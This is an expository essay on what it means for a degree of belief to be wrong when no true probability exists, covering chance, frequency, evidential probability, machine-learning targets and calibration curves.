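# Calibration without a true probability: defining error in degrees of belief when no objective chance exists

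## Degrees of belief, chances and frequencies

Calibration is agreement between degrees of belief and frequencies. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. Researchers apply the same standard to medical risks, people's confidence in their quiz answers and the output of computer models. Calibration is one of several ways to define what would make such a number wrong.

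One day's weather does not make a forecast of a 70% chance of rain correct or incorrect. Rain does not show that 70% was right and 60% wrong, and a dry day does not refute the forecast, which allowed a 30% chance of no rain. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen makes the same point in *Calibration* (1983) with a meteorologist who announces in the morning that the probability of rain is 0.8. The meteorologist may look proud if it rains, but has nothing to be ashamed of if it stays dry.

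### The terms

In everyday speech, people use "probability" and "chance" for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists "There's a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" among the claims people regularly hear, and raises the question of what makes such claims true or false. The answer depends on which of the following the 30% is.

A *credence* is a person's or system's degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. The forecaster's 70% is a credence of 0.7, and "forecaster" here covers any person, method or computer model that issues credences. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, describes how to measure a credence with bets. Mr B names a price for a bet on rain, as a fraction *q* of the stake. Ms A then chooses the stake *S*, which may be positive or negative, so Mr B does not know in advance whether he will be buying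 or selling the bet. He pays *qS*, and gets *S* if it rains. A buyer would want to quote a low price and a seller a high one, so Mr B, who could be either, does best to quote the price he thinks fair. A credence of 0.7 then amounts to a willingness to buy or sell, for 70 pence, a ticket worth £1 if it rains. Two reasonable people with the same evidence may quote different prices, so Gillies prefers to speak of Mr B's probability or Ms A's rather than *the* probability.

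A *chance* is an objective probability of a single event. It does not depend on what anyone knows, so if tomorrow's rain has a chance, that chance is the same for a meteorologist and for someone with no information about the weather. A *relative frequency* is the share of cases in a specified group in which something happened or was true. If it rained on 12 of the 30 days of April, the relative frequency of rain that month was 0.4. An *outcome* is whether an event happened or a statement was true, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Outcomes and relative frequencies in finite groups can be observed, but no one has ever measured a chance directly.

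Credences are *coherent* when they obey the rules of probability. One rule is that a statement never gets less credence than another statement that implies it. Van Fraassen gives an example of how easily people break this rule. Someone in Toronto wants a probability of precipitation today, finds in the almanac that about one day in five has some, and says 1/5. Asked next about snow, the same person looks outside at a cold, overcast December day and says 1/3, even though snow is precipitation. At these odds, the person will pay £5 for a ticket worth £15 if it snows, and will sell for £3 a ticket that pays the buyer £15 if there is any precipitation. The person loses £2 if it snows, because the two £15 payments cancel, and also loses £2 if it stays dry, because neither ticket pays. If it rains without snowing, the loss is £17. Betting prices avoid a guaranteed loss of this kind exactly when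 they satisfy the axioms of probability. This result is the Ramsey–de Finetti theorem, named after the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

Incoherence is one fault in credences that anyone can detect without waiting to see whether it rains. But coherence only concerns how credences fit together, so it does very little to limit how confident a person can be that it will rain. A person who gives 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to no rain is coherent, and so is a person who gives 0.01 and 0.99 on the same morning.

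### The simple definition of error

The natural way to compare a credence with the world is to measure its distance from the true probability, meaning whatever number the credence is supposed to match. Chance is one candidate for that number. If the credence is *c* and the true probability is *p*, the error is |*c* − *p*|. A 70% forecast of rain is off by 0.1 if the true probability is 0.6, and has no error if the true probability is 0.7, whether or not it rains.

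Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call matching the true probability the obvious formulation of correctness for predictions, then explain why it will not work. They assume that nature has a fixed probability distribution over cases and outcomes, so a true probability exists for every case. But a forecaster sees only the outcomes. If it rains tomorrow, the true probability of rain was not 0, but it could have been any other value, including 0.05 or 0.95, and the day cannot be repeated to learn more.

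One possible way to keep the definition is to treat the outcome as the true probability, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A 70% forecast of rain is then off by 0.3 if it rains and by 0.7 if it doesn't. This error can be computed, and methods that score credences against outcomes build on it. But it is a harsh definition of error, because forecasters avoid error only by being certain and right every time, and those who don't know whether it will rain are in error for saying so.

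If the world is deterministic, the chance of rain tomorrow is always 0 or 1, and a forecast of 70% measures only what the forecaster does not know. In *Probabilism* (1989), the English version of a 1931 essay, De Finetti quotes the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who held that the probability of rain tomorrow does not exist. Bertrand thought that rain was already either certain or impossible, because the forces behind the weather follow laws as strict as those that govern the planets. De Finetti rejected determinism, but he agreed that probability exists for a person only as a function of that person's ignorance, and he considered a "true" probability behind it a myth. The statistician A. P. Dawid takes much the same view, with a more practical emphasis, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a study of weather forecasting. He treats a rain forecast as a degree of belief given the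 available information, and argues that it is usually better to regard it as an estimate of the outcome than of an underlying objective probability. No one then has to worry about the "true" probability of rain on a given day.

The simple definition can therefore fail either because the true probability exists but is unknown, or because it does not exist. How much this matters depends on what the belief is about.

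### Four kinds of domain

The simple definition of error is easiest to apply in games of chance. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Benedikt Höltgen (2026) describes a casino game with a symmetrical 8-sided die and a symmetrical 20-sided one. Each face of the first gets 1/8, each face of the second 1/20, and any particular pair of faces 1/160. Practically everyone would accept these numbers, so a gambler with a credence of 1/4 in a given face of the 8-sided die is off by 1/8. But this agreement is a weaker basis than it seems, because the numbers come from describing the dice as symmetrical and ignoring everything else about the throw. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos. Höltgen concludes that even a casino's probabilities depend on a method of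 prediction, and that people use the fair-die figure because in practice they cannot do better.

Rain and illness recur, so earlier days and patients provide plenty of relative frequencies, but no two days have the same pressure and wind, and no two patients have the same body. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Höltgen presumes that the figure came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, and notes that other doctors might sort their patients differently. Jolie herself added that the risk "is different in the case of each woman", a caveat that Dawid (2018) quotes in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*. The 87% may be an accurate frequency for the group, but the statistics don't show whether it was accurate for her.

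Some events happen only once, such as a war breaking out between two particular countries at a particular time. One can group such an event with possible wars between other pairs of countries or in other decades, but it does not come with a ready-made series of trials, as a roll of a die does.

The last group consists of statements that are already true or false. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, discusses experiments in which people say which of two cities has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad, and then how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. Because the answer is already settled, the statement's chance, if it has one, is 0 or 1. A person who picks the right city with 70% confidence is therefore 0.3 away from that chance. It would be odd to call this difference an error, because the person knows a little about the two cities,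 but not enough to be sure, and has reported both facts.

These domains overlap. De Finetti quotes a remark that one can bet on a coin while it is in the air, and can still bet after it has landed so long as nobody has looked. By then the result is a settled fact, but a sensible person would pay the same for the bet. Barack Obama's estimate of "a 55/45 situation" in the hunt for Osama bin Laden, another example in Dawid's lecture, belongs to two domains because the situation would not recur and bin Laden either was in the suspected compound or was not. The domains differ less in the beliefs people hold about them than in what those beliefs can be compared with, which ranges from an agreed probability, through frequencies for groups of unequal cases, to a single outcome.

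### Two refusals

Two of the twentieth century's most influential writers on probability declined, for opposite reasons, to speak of error in a single case.

In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician Richard von Mises confined probability to what he called mass phenomena and repetitive events. His basic notion is the *kollektiv*, an idealised endless sequence of observations. The relative frequency of each result must approach a limit as the sequence grows, and that limit must be the same in any subsequence selected by a rule that uses only earlier results. The second condition expresses the failure of gambling systems. The probability of a result is its limiting frequency within the kollektiv. For a fair die, the limit for a six is 1/6. For mortality, one takes a large group of healthy 40-year-old men and records 1 for each who survives the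 year and 0 for each who dies.

On this definition, a single event has a probability only as a member of some well-defined sequence, because it has no limiting frequency by itself. The same event can belong to several sequences and have a different probability in each. Von Mises refused to apply the theory to the question whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, and in an earlier book, which Gigerenzer quotes, to the question whether Germany would some day be at war with Liberia. He allowed that people could still speak of probability in such cases, just as they use the word "energy" loosely although physicists define it strictly.

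Reviewing von Mises, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) explained that, on von Mises's view, it is meaningless to ask for the probability that a Mr Smith who has just turned 40 will reach 41. Von Mises supported this by observing that Mr Smith belongs to many classes, such as English men, human beings in England and human beings in Europe, each with its own death rate. Broad objected that this argument bears on a different point, and he seems right. If probability is by definition a property of sequences, Mr Smith would have no probability of reaching 41 even if he belonged to only one class.

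If the "70%" in the rain forecast is read as a claim about a sequence of days, it can be false, but it is no longer about tomorrow. If it is read as a claim about tomorrow, von Mises's theory does not apply to it. Even the sequence reading does not quite provide an observable standard, because real records are finite and no finite record determines a limit. Von Mises answered that geometry also uses infinite lines, though every real line ends. This defends the idealisation well enough, but the limit is still as unobserved as chance was.

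De Finetti held instead that probability applies to the single case and is somebody's degree of belief. He wrote that however a person evaluates the probability of an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". On his view, only incoherence is open to criticism. A numerologist who gives 9/10 to the number 7 coming up in a lottery draw and 8/10 to the number 39 must give the pair at least 7/10, because the credence that one or the other fails to appear can be at most 1/10 + 2/10. If the numerologist does so, there is no further logical objection. De Finetti was happy to call such a person crazy, but he compared the case to someone who thinks castor oil the most delicious drink in the world, and asked what it would mean to say that this person is in error.

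De Finetti argued that even 1,000 tosses with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails would not confirm a probability of 1/2, because together they are a single event, one sequence out of 2<sup>1000</sup>. A person who gives 1/2 to heads on every toss, and treats the tosses as independent, gives each of those sequences the same tiny credence, including a run of 1,000 heads. This person must also be more than 99% sure that the share of heads will fall between 45% and 55%, but that is another credence. They would consider a share of 80% wildly improbable without ruling it out.

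This is hard to fault as logic but less convincing as advice, since hardly anyone who saw 800 heads would go on offering even odds, and de Finetti did not ask them to. In a 1962 remark quoted by Dawid, he maintained that no fact can prove or disprove a belief, but he saw no difficulty in letting a comparison between probabilities and actual events influence his further judgment.

The difference between good and bad forecasters shows over many forecasts. Höltgen notes that one expects about 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 to occur, and about 90 of 100 forecast at 0.9, though either forecast is compatible with any single event occurring or not. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) explains that an individual forecast has only one observation to test it, while a collection has many. Yet a collection of credences can match the observed frequency even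 if none of them is right, and can miss it even if none is wrong. This leaves open what relation to the world makes beliefs right or wrong, and whether a single belief can have it or only a collection.

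## Attempts to supply a true probability

To measure how far a credence is from the true probability, we need a value for the true probability. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several ways to supply one. Most proposals work well for dice but badly for questions that already have an answer. A digit of pi that nobody has computed is therefore a useful hard case. A person with a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 seems to have made no mistake.

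### Chance as the target

The philosopher Alan Hájek holds that credences aim at chances as full beliefs aim at the truth. A full belief that it will rain is wrong if it stays dry, and on Hájek's view a credence of 0.7 in rain is wrong if the chance of rain is not 0.7. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) turns this view into a measure of error, on which the ideal credence in a statement is its chance and a credence is worse the further it lies from that chance.

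In *Chance, Credence and Circles* (2017), Cariani imagines that Steph is certain that Diana has a 0.4 chance of making a three-point basketball shot, yet has a credence of 0.9 that Diana will make it. Most people would judge that something is wrong with Steph's credence, even if the ball goes in. It is wrong because it breaks the Principal Principle, the philosopher David Lewis's rule that, roughly, people who know the chance of an event must adopt it as their credence.

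Nobody can observe a chance, but on Hájek's view we can sometimes tell that a credence is wrong without knowing the chance. Suppose a person knows that a bent coin has a chance of heads of either 0.4 or 0.6, but not which. A credence of 0.9 is then too high, because lowering it to 0.6 brings it closer to the chance in both cases. A credence between 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't have this error, since moving it closer to one possible chance moves it further from the other. In general, credences avoid this error only if they are weighted averages of the possible chances.

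Measuring error against objective chance causes trouble once an event is over. Jenann Ismael explains in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* that, in Lewis's framework, the chance of a future event can take any value from 0 to 1, but the chance of a past event is either 0 or 1. A person with a credence of 0.5 in heads may therefore have no error while a fair coin is in the air and an error of 0.5 as soon as it lands out of sight, despite having learned nothing.

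A defender can reply that the relevant chance is the earlier one, from when the coin was in the air. This works for coins, but it is hard to see which date to choose for the question of whether Hyderabad has more inhabitants than Islamabad. The relevant chance would be the chance, at some past date, that Hyderabad would outgrow Islamabad, and a person answering a quiz question isn't estimating that.

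No choice of date gives a mathematical claim a chance between 0 and 1. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so its chance is always 1, and the chance of a mathematical falsehood is always 0. Among the digits of pi that people have computed, each of the ten turns up about a tenth of the time, so 0.1 is a sensible credence that the digit in the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal place is a 7. Measured against the chance, that credence is off by 0.9 if the digit is a 7 and by 0.1 if it isn't. A person who spreads credence evenly over all ten digits is certain to be off by 0.9 about the true digit and by 0.1 about each of the other nine, while someone who picks a digit on a whim, feels certain of it and happens to be right has no error.

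The reasoning about the bent coin makes this problem worse. A credence of 0.9 was at fault there because another credence was closer to every possible chance. The only possible chance of the true digit is 1, so a credence of 1 in that digit is closer to it than 0.1 is. By the same standard, 0.1 is also at fault, even though the only way to correct it is to compute the digit.

The best reply is probably to accept that a credence can be reasonable and still be in error, just as people can hold false beliefs for excellent reasons. But then chance adds nothing on settled questions. The chance there is already 0 or 1, so a credence's distance from the chance is the same as its distance from the truth, and one might as well score credences directly against outcomes.

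The philosopher Richard Pettigrew prefers to measure credences by their closeness to the truth, even where chances exist. According to Cariani, Pettigrew objects that on virtually every theory of chance, chances are "information-losing summaries of the truths". If the chance of heads is a pattern in how coins land, for example, a complete list of the results contains all the information in the chance and more, and it is unclear why a believer who cares about truth should aim at the summary. Pettigrew derives deference to chance (the Principal Principle) from a different rule, which forbids a credence if some alternative has a smaller expected distance from the truth under every possible chance function. Cariani suspects that anyone who doubts the Principal Principle will also doubt this rule.

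### Cases alike in all relevant respects

Von Mises defined probabilities as limiting frequencies but would not apply them to single events. In 1968 the statistician Harry Roberts proposed a way to assign them to single events, which Dawid describes in the 1982 study of weather forecasting. Under Roberts's proposal, the true probability of rain tomorrow is the limiting relative frequency of rain on days that, at the time of the forecast, are indistinguishable from tomorrow in all relevant respects.

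Defining probability as a limiting frequency suits coin tosses best. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018), a survey of what people mean by the risk to one person or on one day, uses repeated tosses of a possibly biased coin as the standard example. In practice the share of heads tends to settle down, which gives some support to the assumption that a limit exists.

With weather, the harder part is picking the days. Dawid doubted in 1982 that this selection was practically meaningful, or that different forecasters would agree on it. If the "relevant" respects in which days must match include everything that affects rain, and the weather is deterministic, then the matching days either all have rain or all stay dry, and the true probability is again 0 or 1. If they include less, someone has to decide what to leave out. Defining a relevant respect as one that changes the true probability of rain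 would be circular, because the selection was supposed to define that probability.

A defender of Roberts could reply that the days only have to seem identical at the time of the forecast. Differences that no one can yet detect wouldn't count, so the frequency could be 0.7 even in a deterministic world. This is a fair answer, but it makes the true probability depend on what the forecaster can measure, since a forecaster with better instruments would select different days.

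Since no two days match exactly, some people interpret the probability of a one-off event as an average over imagined repetitions, such as reruns of the whole past and future of the Earth's weather. In a survey, Dawid calls this "metaphysical" probability and finds it closer to science fiction than to science, because nobody can observe any universe but this one. Dawid accepts that it helps people picture a risk. For example, a website can show a patient's "possible futures" as symbols, red for those in which the disease occurs and green for the rest, and the patient can learn from the proportion of red without believing that the futures exist.

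For the digit of pi, the obvious frequency is the share of 7s among the digits already computed, which is about 0.1 and agrees with the sensible credence. But the digits are alike only if one ignores their positions, and a digit's position determines its value. People who can't compute the digit can't use its position, so the 0.1 seems to reflect their limits more than anything about the digit.

### What the evidence supports

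If the sensible credence depends on what people know, one could make the true probability depend on it too. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, do so with *evidential probability*, which measures how well a body of evidence supports a statement. On their account, if an ideally rational thinker with the same evidence would have a credence of 0.7 in rain, then the evidential probability of rain is 0.7.

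Buchanan and Dogramaci's main example shows how evidential probability differs from chance. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. You know the arrangement but haven't seen the first result. The chance of heads on the second toss is now 0 or 1, and people might have any credence in heads, but the evidential probability is 1/2. Buchanan and Dogramaci also argue that a credence simply is a belief about evidential probability. On this view, someone with a credence of 0.9 in heads on the second toss has a false belief in the ordinary sense.

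Evidential probability seems to apply more widely than the other candidates. People have evidence about individual wars and city populations, so evidential probabilities could exist for them even if useful frequencies and intermediate chances do not. But nobody can observe evidential probabilities, and it is not obvious what determines their values.

Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that the ideal thinker's credences match the correct evidential probabilities but do not determine them. They trace these probabilities to *ur-priors*, which measure how plausible each statement is in itself, before any evidence comes in. Evidence then updates these starting values. Buchanan and Dogramaci leave open what determines the ur-priors, and suggest that they may be necessary, like the truths of mathematics or morality.

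De Finetti would have objected that two coherent people can start from different priors, update them on the same evidence and end up with different credences in rain, and that nothing makes one of them the ideal thinker. Buchanan and Dogramaci assume that a fixed body of evidence never gives a statement more than one evidential probability. They argue that this assumption is modest, because denying it would mean saying that the chance of rain is both 10% and 25%. But their argument does not apply to de Finetti's view, which is that rain has no probability apart from people's opinions.

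In another reply to sceptics, they say it is firm common sense that the second toss has a probability of 1/2, so only a very powerful argument could show otherwise. They also allow that some statements, such as that it will be raining in Paris in exactly 100 years, have no precise evidential probability, and ask sceptics to accept only that some statements do. The coin example may persuade even a sceptic, but the 1/2 in it comes from the known chance of the first toss, through the Principal Principle. The question about Hyderabad and Islamabad involves no known chance, so the example offers little help where a substitute for chance is most needed.

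Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that people should assess every credence, including their own earlier ones, by the evidence they themselves have now. Suppose that on Monday evening a forecaster reasonably gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, and it rains. On this view, anyone who has seen the rain has evidence that makes its probability 1, and should assess the forecast as false. They can still call the forecaster rational, but they would have to say the same of a rational forecaster who gave 60%. All intermediate credences are false by this standard once the outcome is known, much as they were by the standard of chance once the coin had landed.

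The same problem arises for mathematical statements, even before anyone knows the answer. An ideally rational thinker is coherent, and so never gives a statement less credence than another that implies it. The definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic imply the digit in its 10<sup>100</sup>th place, so a thinker who is certain of them must also be certain of the digit, without doing any calculation. The evidential probability of a 7 is therefore 0 or 1, and an ordinary person's credence of 0.1 is false.

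One could instead imagine a thinker who reasons well but has limited time to compute, and who would presumably settle on 0.1. But such a thinker is not fully coherent, and someone has to decide how much computing to allow, because with enough of it the answer goes back to 0 or 1.

### The best prediction from a list of features

Researchers in machine learning, who build computer models that learn from examples, usually define the true probability without mentioning a thinker. Let *x* be a list of features of a case, such as the pressure and wind on a given day, and let *y* be the outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The target is

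*p*\*(*x*) = E[*y* | *x*],

the average outcome among cases with the features *x*. Because *y* is always 0 or 1, this average is also the probability of rain given those features. Gopalan and Hu call *p*\* the "ground truth". They model nature as a joint distribution over features and outcomes from which cases come, rather as balls come out of an urn.

The value of *p*\* depends on the list. Suppose the urn contains 1,000 days, and it rained on 400 of them. Pressure was falling on 500 of the days, and it rained on 350 of those. The wind was from the west on 250 of the falling-pressure days, and it rained on 225 of those. For a day with falling pressure and a west wind, *p*\* is 0.4 if the list is empty, 0.7 if it contains only pressure and 0.9 if it contains pressure and wind direction. A forecast of 0.7 for that day has an error of 0.3, 0 or 0.2, respectively. If the list also includes the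 date, each day is in a group of its own and *p*\* is 0 or 1.

Dawid's survey mentions a dispute in which this had practical consequences. Experts in forensic DNA profiling disagreed about whether to treat the genes of different people in the same subpopulation as independent or as correlated. Dawid had pointed out in 1998 that both assumptions fit into a single statistical model, so the two sides did not actually contradict each other. In that model, the genes are independent or correlated depending on what one takes as already known.

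One defence of *p*\* is that it should vary with the list, because people can act only on the features they have. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being without one in the rain. This person should carry the umbrella whenever *p*\*(*x*) is at least 0.1, and nobody with the same list can do better on average. Acting on a forecast that differs from *p*\* can therefore increase a person's average loss. The defence is sound, but it replaces the probability of rain tomorrow with the probability of rain on days that share certain features with tomorrow.

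Treating events as random draws from an urn assumes more than treating them as entries in a list. Real days are not drawn at random from a fixed population, and as the climate changes, the weather of the last century and that of the next have different distributions. A war between two particular countries, or a particular digit of pi, has no distribution until somebody chooses a population of wars or digits.

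What makes *p*\* useful, even though forecasters never see it, is a way of splitting the average squared difference between forecasts *p*(*x*) and outcomes:

E[(*y* − *p*(*x*))²] = E[(*p*(*x*) − *p*\*(*x*))²] + E[(*y* − *p*\*(*x*))²].

The first term on the right is the forecaster's distance from *p*\*. The second is the scatter of outcomes around *p*\*, which is the same for every forecaster, so the forecaster with the smallest total is also the closest to *p*\*. A computer model can therefore approach *p*\* in training even though no one knows its values.

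The total is not enough to work out the size of each term, however. A forecaster who always gives rain a 50% chance has an average squared difference of 0.25, however often it rains. If rain is as random as a coin toss given the features, all of the 0.25 is scatter and the forecaster has made no error. If the features determine rain through some pattern the forecaster has missed, *p*\* is always 0 or 1 and all of the 0.25 is error. Gopalan and Hu note that one can't use this method to distinguish a random world from a deterministic one that is too complex for the forecaster.

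### Whether every probability depends on a model

Höltgen argues that every probability, not just *p*\*, has this kind of dependence and comes from a *prediction method* with two parts. The *abstraction* is a simplified description of the situation, and the *predictor* is a rule that turns the description into a number. A rain forecaster measures temperature and air pressure, ignores the country's GDP, and feeds the measurements into a computer model. Another forecaster could measure temperature at other places and times, or use another model, and get a different number.

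Observed frequencies fit this scheme too. A doctor who reads a patient's risk from a table of past cases has first classified the patient, and the table serves as the predictor. Höltgen treats the odds on dice in the same way, with symmetry as the abstraction. A puzzle in Dawid's survey supports the point. When two coins are tossed, one can list three possible results (no heads, one head or two heads) or four (if order counts). Treating the results on a list as equally likely gives exactly one head a probability of 1/3 on the first list and 1/2 on the second. Experience with coins favours 1/2, but the rule of treating results as equally likely does not by itself determine which list to use.

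Höltgen concludes that even supposedly objective probabilities depend on a model, contrary to the common assumption that statistics and machine learning try to recover a true distribution behind the data. A believer in chance can reply that every figure for a mountain's height depends on some method of measurement, but the mountain has a height anyway. In the same way, a radioactive atom could have a definite chance of decaying this year even if physicists need a model to estimate it.

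This answer seems right but incomplete. The need for a method to arrive at a number does not show that there is nothing for the method to get right. But surveyors who measure a mountain in different ways can expect to agree, whereas two good methods of forecasting rain may give 0.7 and 0.9 for the same day and both be accurate over the groups they use. And people can compare a credence only with numbers that somebody has. Someone who says that a gambler's credence of 1/4 in one face of an 8-sided die is off by 1/8 is comparing it with the number given by a method that assumes symmetry. Someone with a device for predicting throws would compute a different error.

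Some methods can be better than others even though they all depend on a model. Höltgen judges methods by whether their predictions add up to the number of events that occur, and other writers construct probabilities from this kind of agreement with frequencies.

### The share of human judges

Some machine learning researchers show the same item to many people, called annotators, and use the share who choose each answer as an observable target. If 60 out of 100 annotators call an online comment hateful, the target is 0.6, and a model that gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6 has no error. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice for language tasks on which people plausibly disagree, such as recognising emotions in a text or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

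Unlike the other candidates, this one gives a single item its own frequency, because many people judge the same item. But researchers need enough people to estimate that frequency well. If 70% of a population would call a comment hateful, there is about a 92% chance that between five and nine people in a random sample of ten will do so. Most datasets record only one annotation per item, and Baan and colleagues note that it is unclear how many are enough. Researchers also have to separate real disagreement from careless answers.

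The target also depends on the population sampled and the instructions annotators receive. If 90% of one group and 10% of another find a comment hateful, a sample with equal numbers from each gives a target of 0.5, which describes neither group. Researchers can ask annotators for their own opinions or tell them to apply one prescribed standard. In the second case, each item has by definition a single right answer, so any remaining disagreement counts as a mistake.

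Whether the share is a true probability depends on the question. A model asked how many readers would find a comment hateful should predict the share of readers who do. But when the question is which of two cities is larger, the share measures only what people think. If 80 out of 100 people pick the wrong city, the target for the false answer is 0.8, and a model that correctly gives it 0.1 is counted as off by 0.7. For the digit of pi, a survey would likewise show only which digits people like to guess.

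Baan and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse disagreement among people with a model's uncertainty about its own answer. If a model gives equal probabilities to "hateful" and "not hateful", this may mean that people are evenly split or that the model's answer is unreliable. They recommend using these probabilities to represent disagreement among people and expressing the model's uncertainty about its answer in some other way. The share of annotators who choose an answer can't test that uncertainty, so researchers collect many different items on which a model is 90% confident and count how often it is right.

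## Comparing a group of beliefs with a frequency

People can learn very little about a credence of 0.7 from one outcome, but a lot from many. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a judge who has a credence of 0.7 in each of 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 are true. Something is clearly wrong with the judge's credences, and the three psychologists say so even though they start from de Finetti's view that there is no correct probability for a credence to match.

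This method compares the credence with the share of true statements in the group, which anyone can count. Dawid wrote in 1982 that when people judge weather forecasters this way, "we do not have to concern ourselves" with any day's true probability of rain. Roberts wanted to collect matching days, but Dawid's days need only have the same forecast, so a thundery July afternoon and a drizzly November morning can belong to one group. The method therefore does not need repeated trials under constant conditions.

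Comparing a group of beliefs with a frequency also works for the digits of pi. Of the first 1,000 decimal places, 95 are 7s. A person who gave each place a credence of 0.1 of being a 7, without looking them up, would have expected 100. The average credence differs from the frequency by only 0.005, although each credence is at least 0.1 away from the correct value, which arithmetic fixes at 0 or 1.

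### The calibration curve

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Collect many credences in statements whose truth is known or soon will be.
2. Sort the credences by size, for example by putting everything from 0.60 to 0.69 in one category.
3. Work out the share of true statements in each category.
4. Plot the average credence in each category against that share.

The result is a *calibration curve*. In Dawid's definition, the series of forecasts is infinitely long, at least in principle, and a forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, where credence equals frequency. People are overconfident if only 70% of the statements to which they give a credence of 0.8 are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

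Suppose a forecaster issues 20 forecasts at 0.7, of which 11 come true, and 10 forecasts at 0.9, of which 9 come true. The frequencies are 0.55 and 0.9, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by the number of forecasts gives

(20 × 0.15 + 10 × 0) / 30 = 0.10.

The psychologists Adams and Adams used an average of this kind in 1961. Other researchers preferred to average the squared gaps, which gives 0.015 here. Neither number distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, since both would be unchanged if 17 of the 20 forecasts at 0.7 had come true.

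The same procedure works for ranges. A person can name a low and a high figure for the population of Brazil and be 98% sure that the true value lies between them. Over many such questions, about 2% of the true values should fall outside their ranges. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 50% of them fell outside.

### How much could be luck

A forecaster who gives 20 statements a credence of 0.7 each, and treats them as independent, expects 14 to be true. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically differs from 14, is √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2. The actual count of 11 is about one and a half standard deviations too low. The forecaster's credences imply an 11% probability of 11 or fewer true statements and a 22% probability of a count at least three away from 14, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation.

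Attributing the gap to luck becomes less reasonable as the record gets longer. If 110 out of 200 forecasts at 0.7 come true, the gap is still 0.15, but the count is more than four standard deviations below the expected 140. The forecaster's own credences give such a poor result a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. For the judge with 25 truths out of 10,000, the shortfall is about 150 standard deviations.

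These calculations use the forecaster's credences, not chances, to work out how surprising the record should be to the forecaster. But they also rely on independence, which is easy to get wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against putting a few questions to many people, because some questions are deceptive. One of their examples is whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If 20 people each give Ireland a credence of 0.7, all 20 are wrong about the same fact. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in Ireland should give those 20 misses a probability of 0.3, which is not very surprising.

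Even statements on unrelated subjects may not be independent for the person who judges them. Dawid reports an argument by the statistician Harrison about one person estimating physically unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. People who suspect that they are overconfident should become less sure about mercury when they learn that they were wrong about the tower. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider people who learn no outcomes until they have finished forecasting. If such people regard a set of events as interchangeable, they expect to be well calibrated on it only if they also regard the events as independent. (Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before the next forecast always expect to be calibrated.) So when a record is too bad to be luck, either the credences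 of 0.7 or the assumption of independence may be wrong.

Höltgen gives a bound that does not assume independence, because it counts samples. Imagine a large set of forecasts that are too high by 0.2 on average. Of all possible samples of 200 forecasts from this set, no more than about 10% have an average excess below 0.05. For samples of 500, the limit is 0.4%. So few large samples make a badly calibrated forecaster look good. But to apply this to next year's forecasts, one has to assume that past and future forecasts resemble random draws from one set, and counting samples cannot establish that.

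### Why correct frequencies guarantee calibration

Van Fraassen asked what forecasters have to get right in order to be calibrated. Suppose a forecaster sorts each day into exactly one reference class, such as days with falling pressure and a west wind, and announces the relative frequency of rain in that class. If the sorting is correct, and the frequencies are correct for the days in question, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Van Fraassen called this the *calibration lemma*. The proof takes four steps:

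1. Take all the days on which the forecaster announced some number *r*.
2. These days make up one or more complete reference classes, because all the days in a class get the same forecast. In each of these classes, the frequency of rain is *r*.
3. A class of *n* days therefore contains *r* × *n* rainy days. Since no day is in two classes, one can add up the rainy days class by class without counting any twice.
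4. The total number of rainy days is *r* times the total number of days, so it rained on a share *r* of the days with a forecast of *r*.

For example, suppose the forecaster announces a probability of 0.7 for rain on each of 40 days. It rains on 7 of the 10 days in one class and 21 of the 30 days in the other, for a total of 28 of the 40 days, or 70%.

If the classes overlap, the proof fails at the second step. Suppose pressure was falling on 100 days and it rained on 70 of them, including all 20 of those days that were in December. A forecaster who puts those 20 days in a separate December class but still announces 0.7 on the other 80 will see rain on only 50 of them, or 62.5%. Both frequencies may be correct for their classes, but the forecaster did not apply the first one to its whole class. Calibration can also fail if the frequencies are correct for days in general but the days in the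 record are unusual, which van Fraassen attributes to bad luck.

Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, points out that every division of cases into groups yields a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who announces the frequency in each group, and that every perfectly calibrated forecaster corresponds to such a division. Being calibrated therefore means having the correct frequencies for some set of reference classes, which may not be the classes anyone would have chosen.

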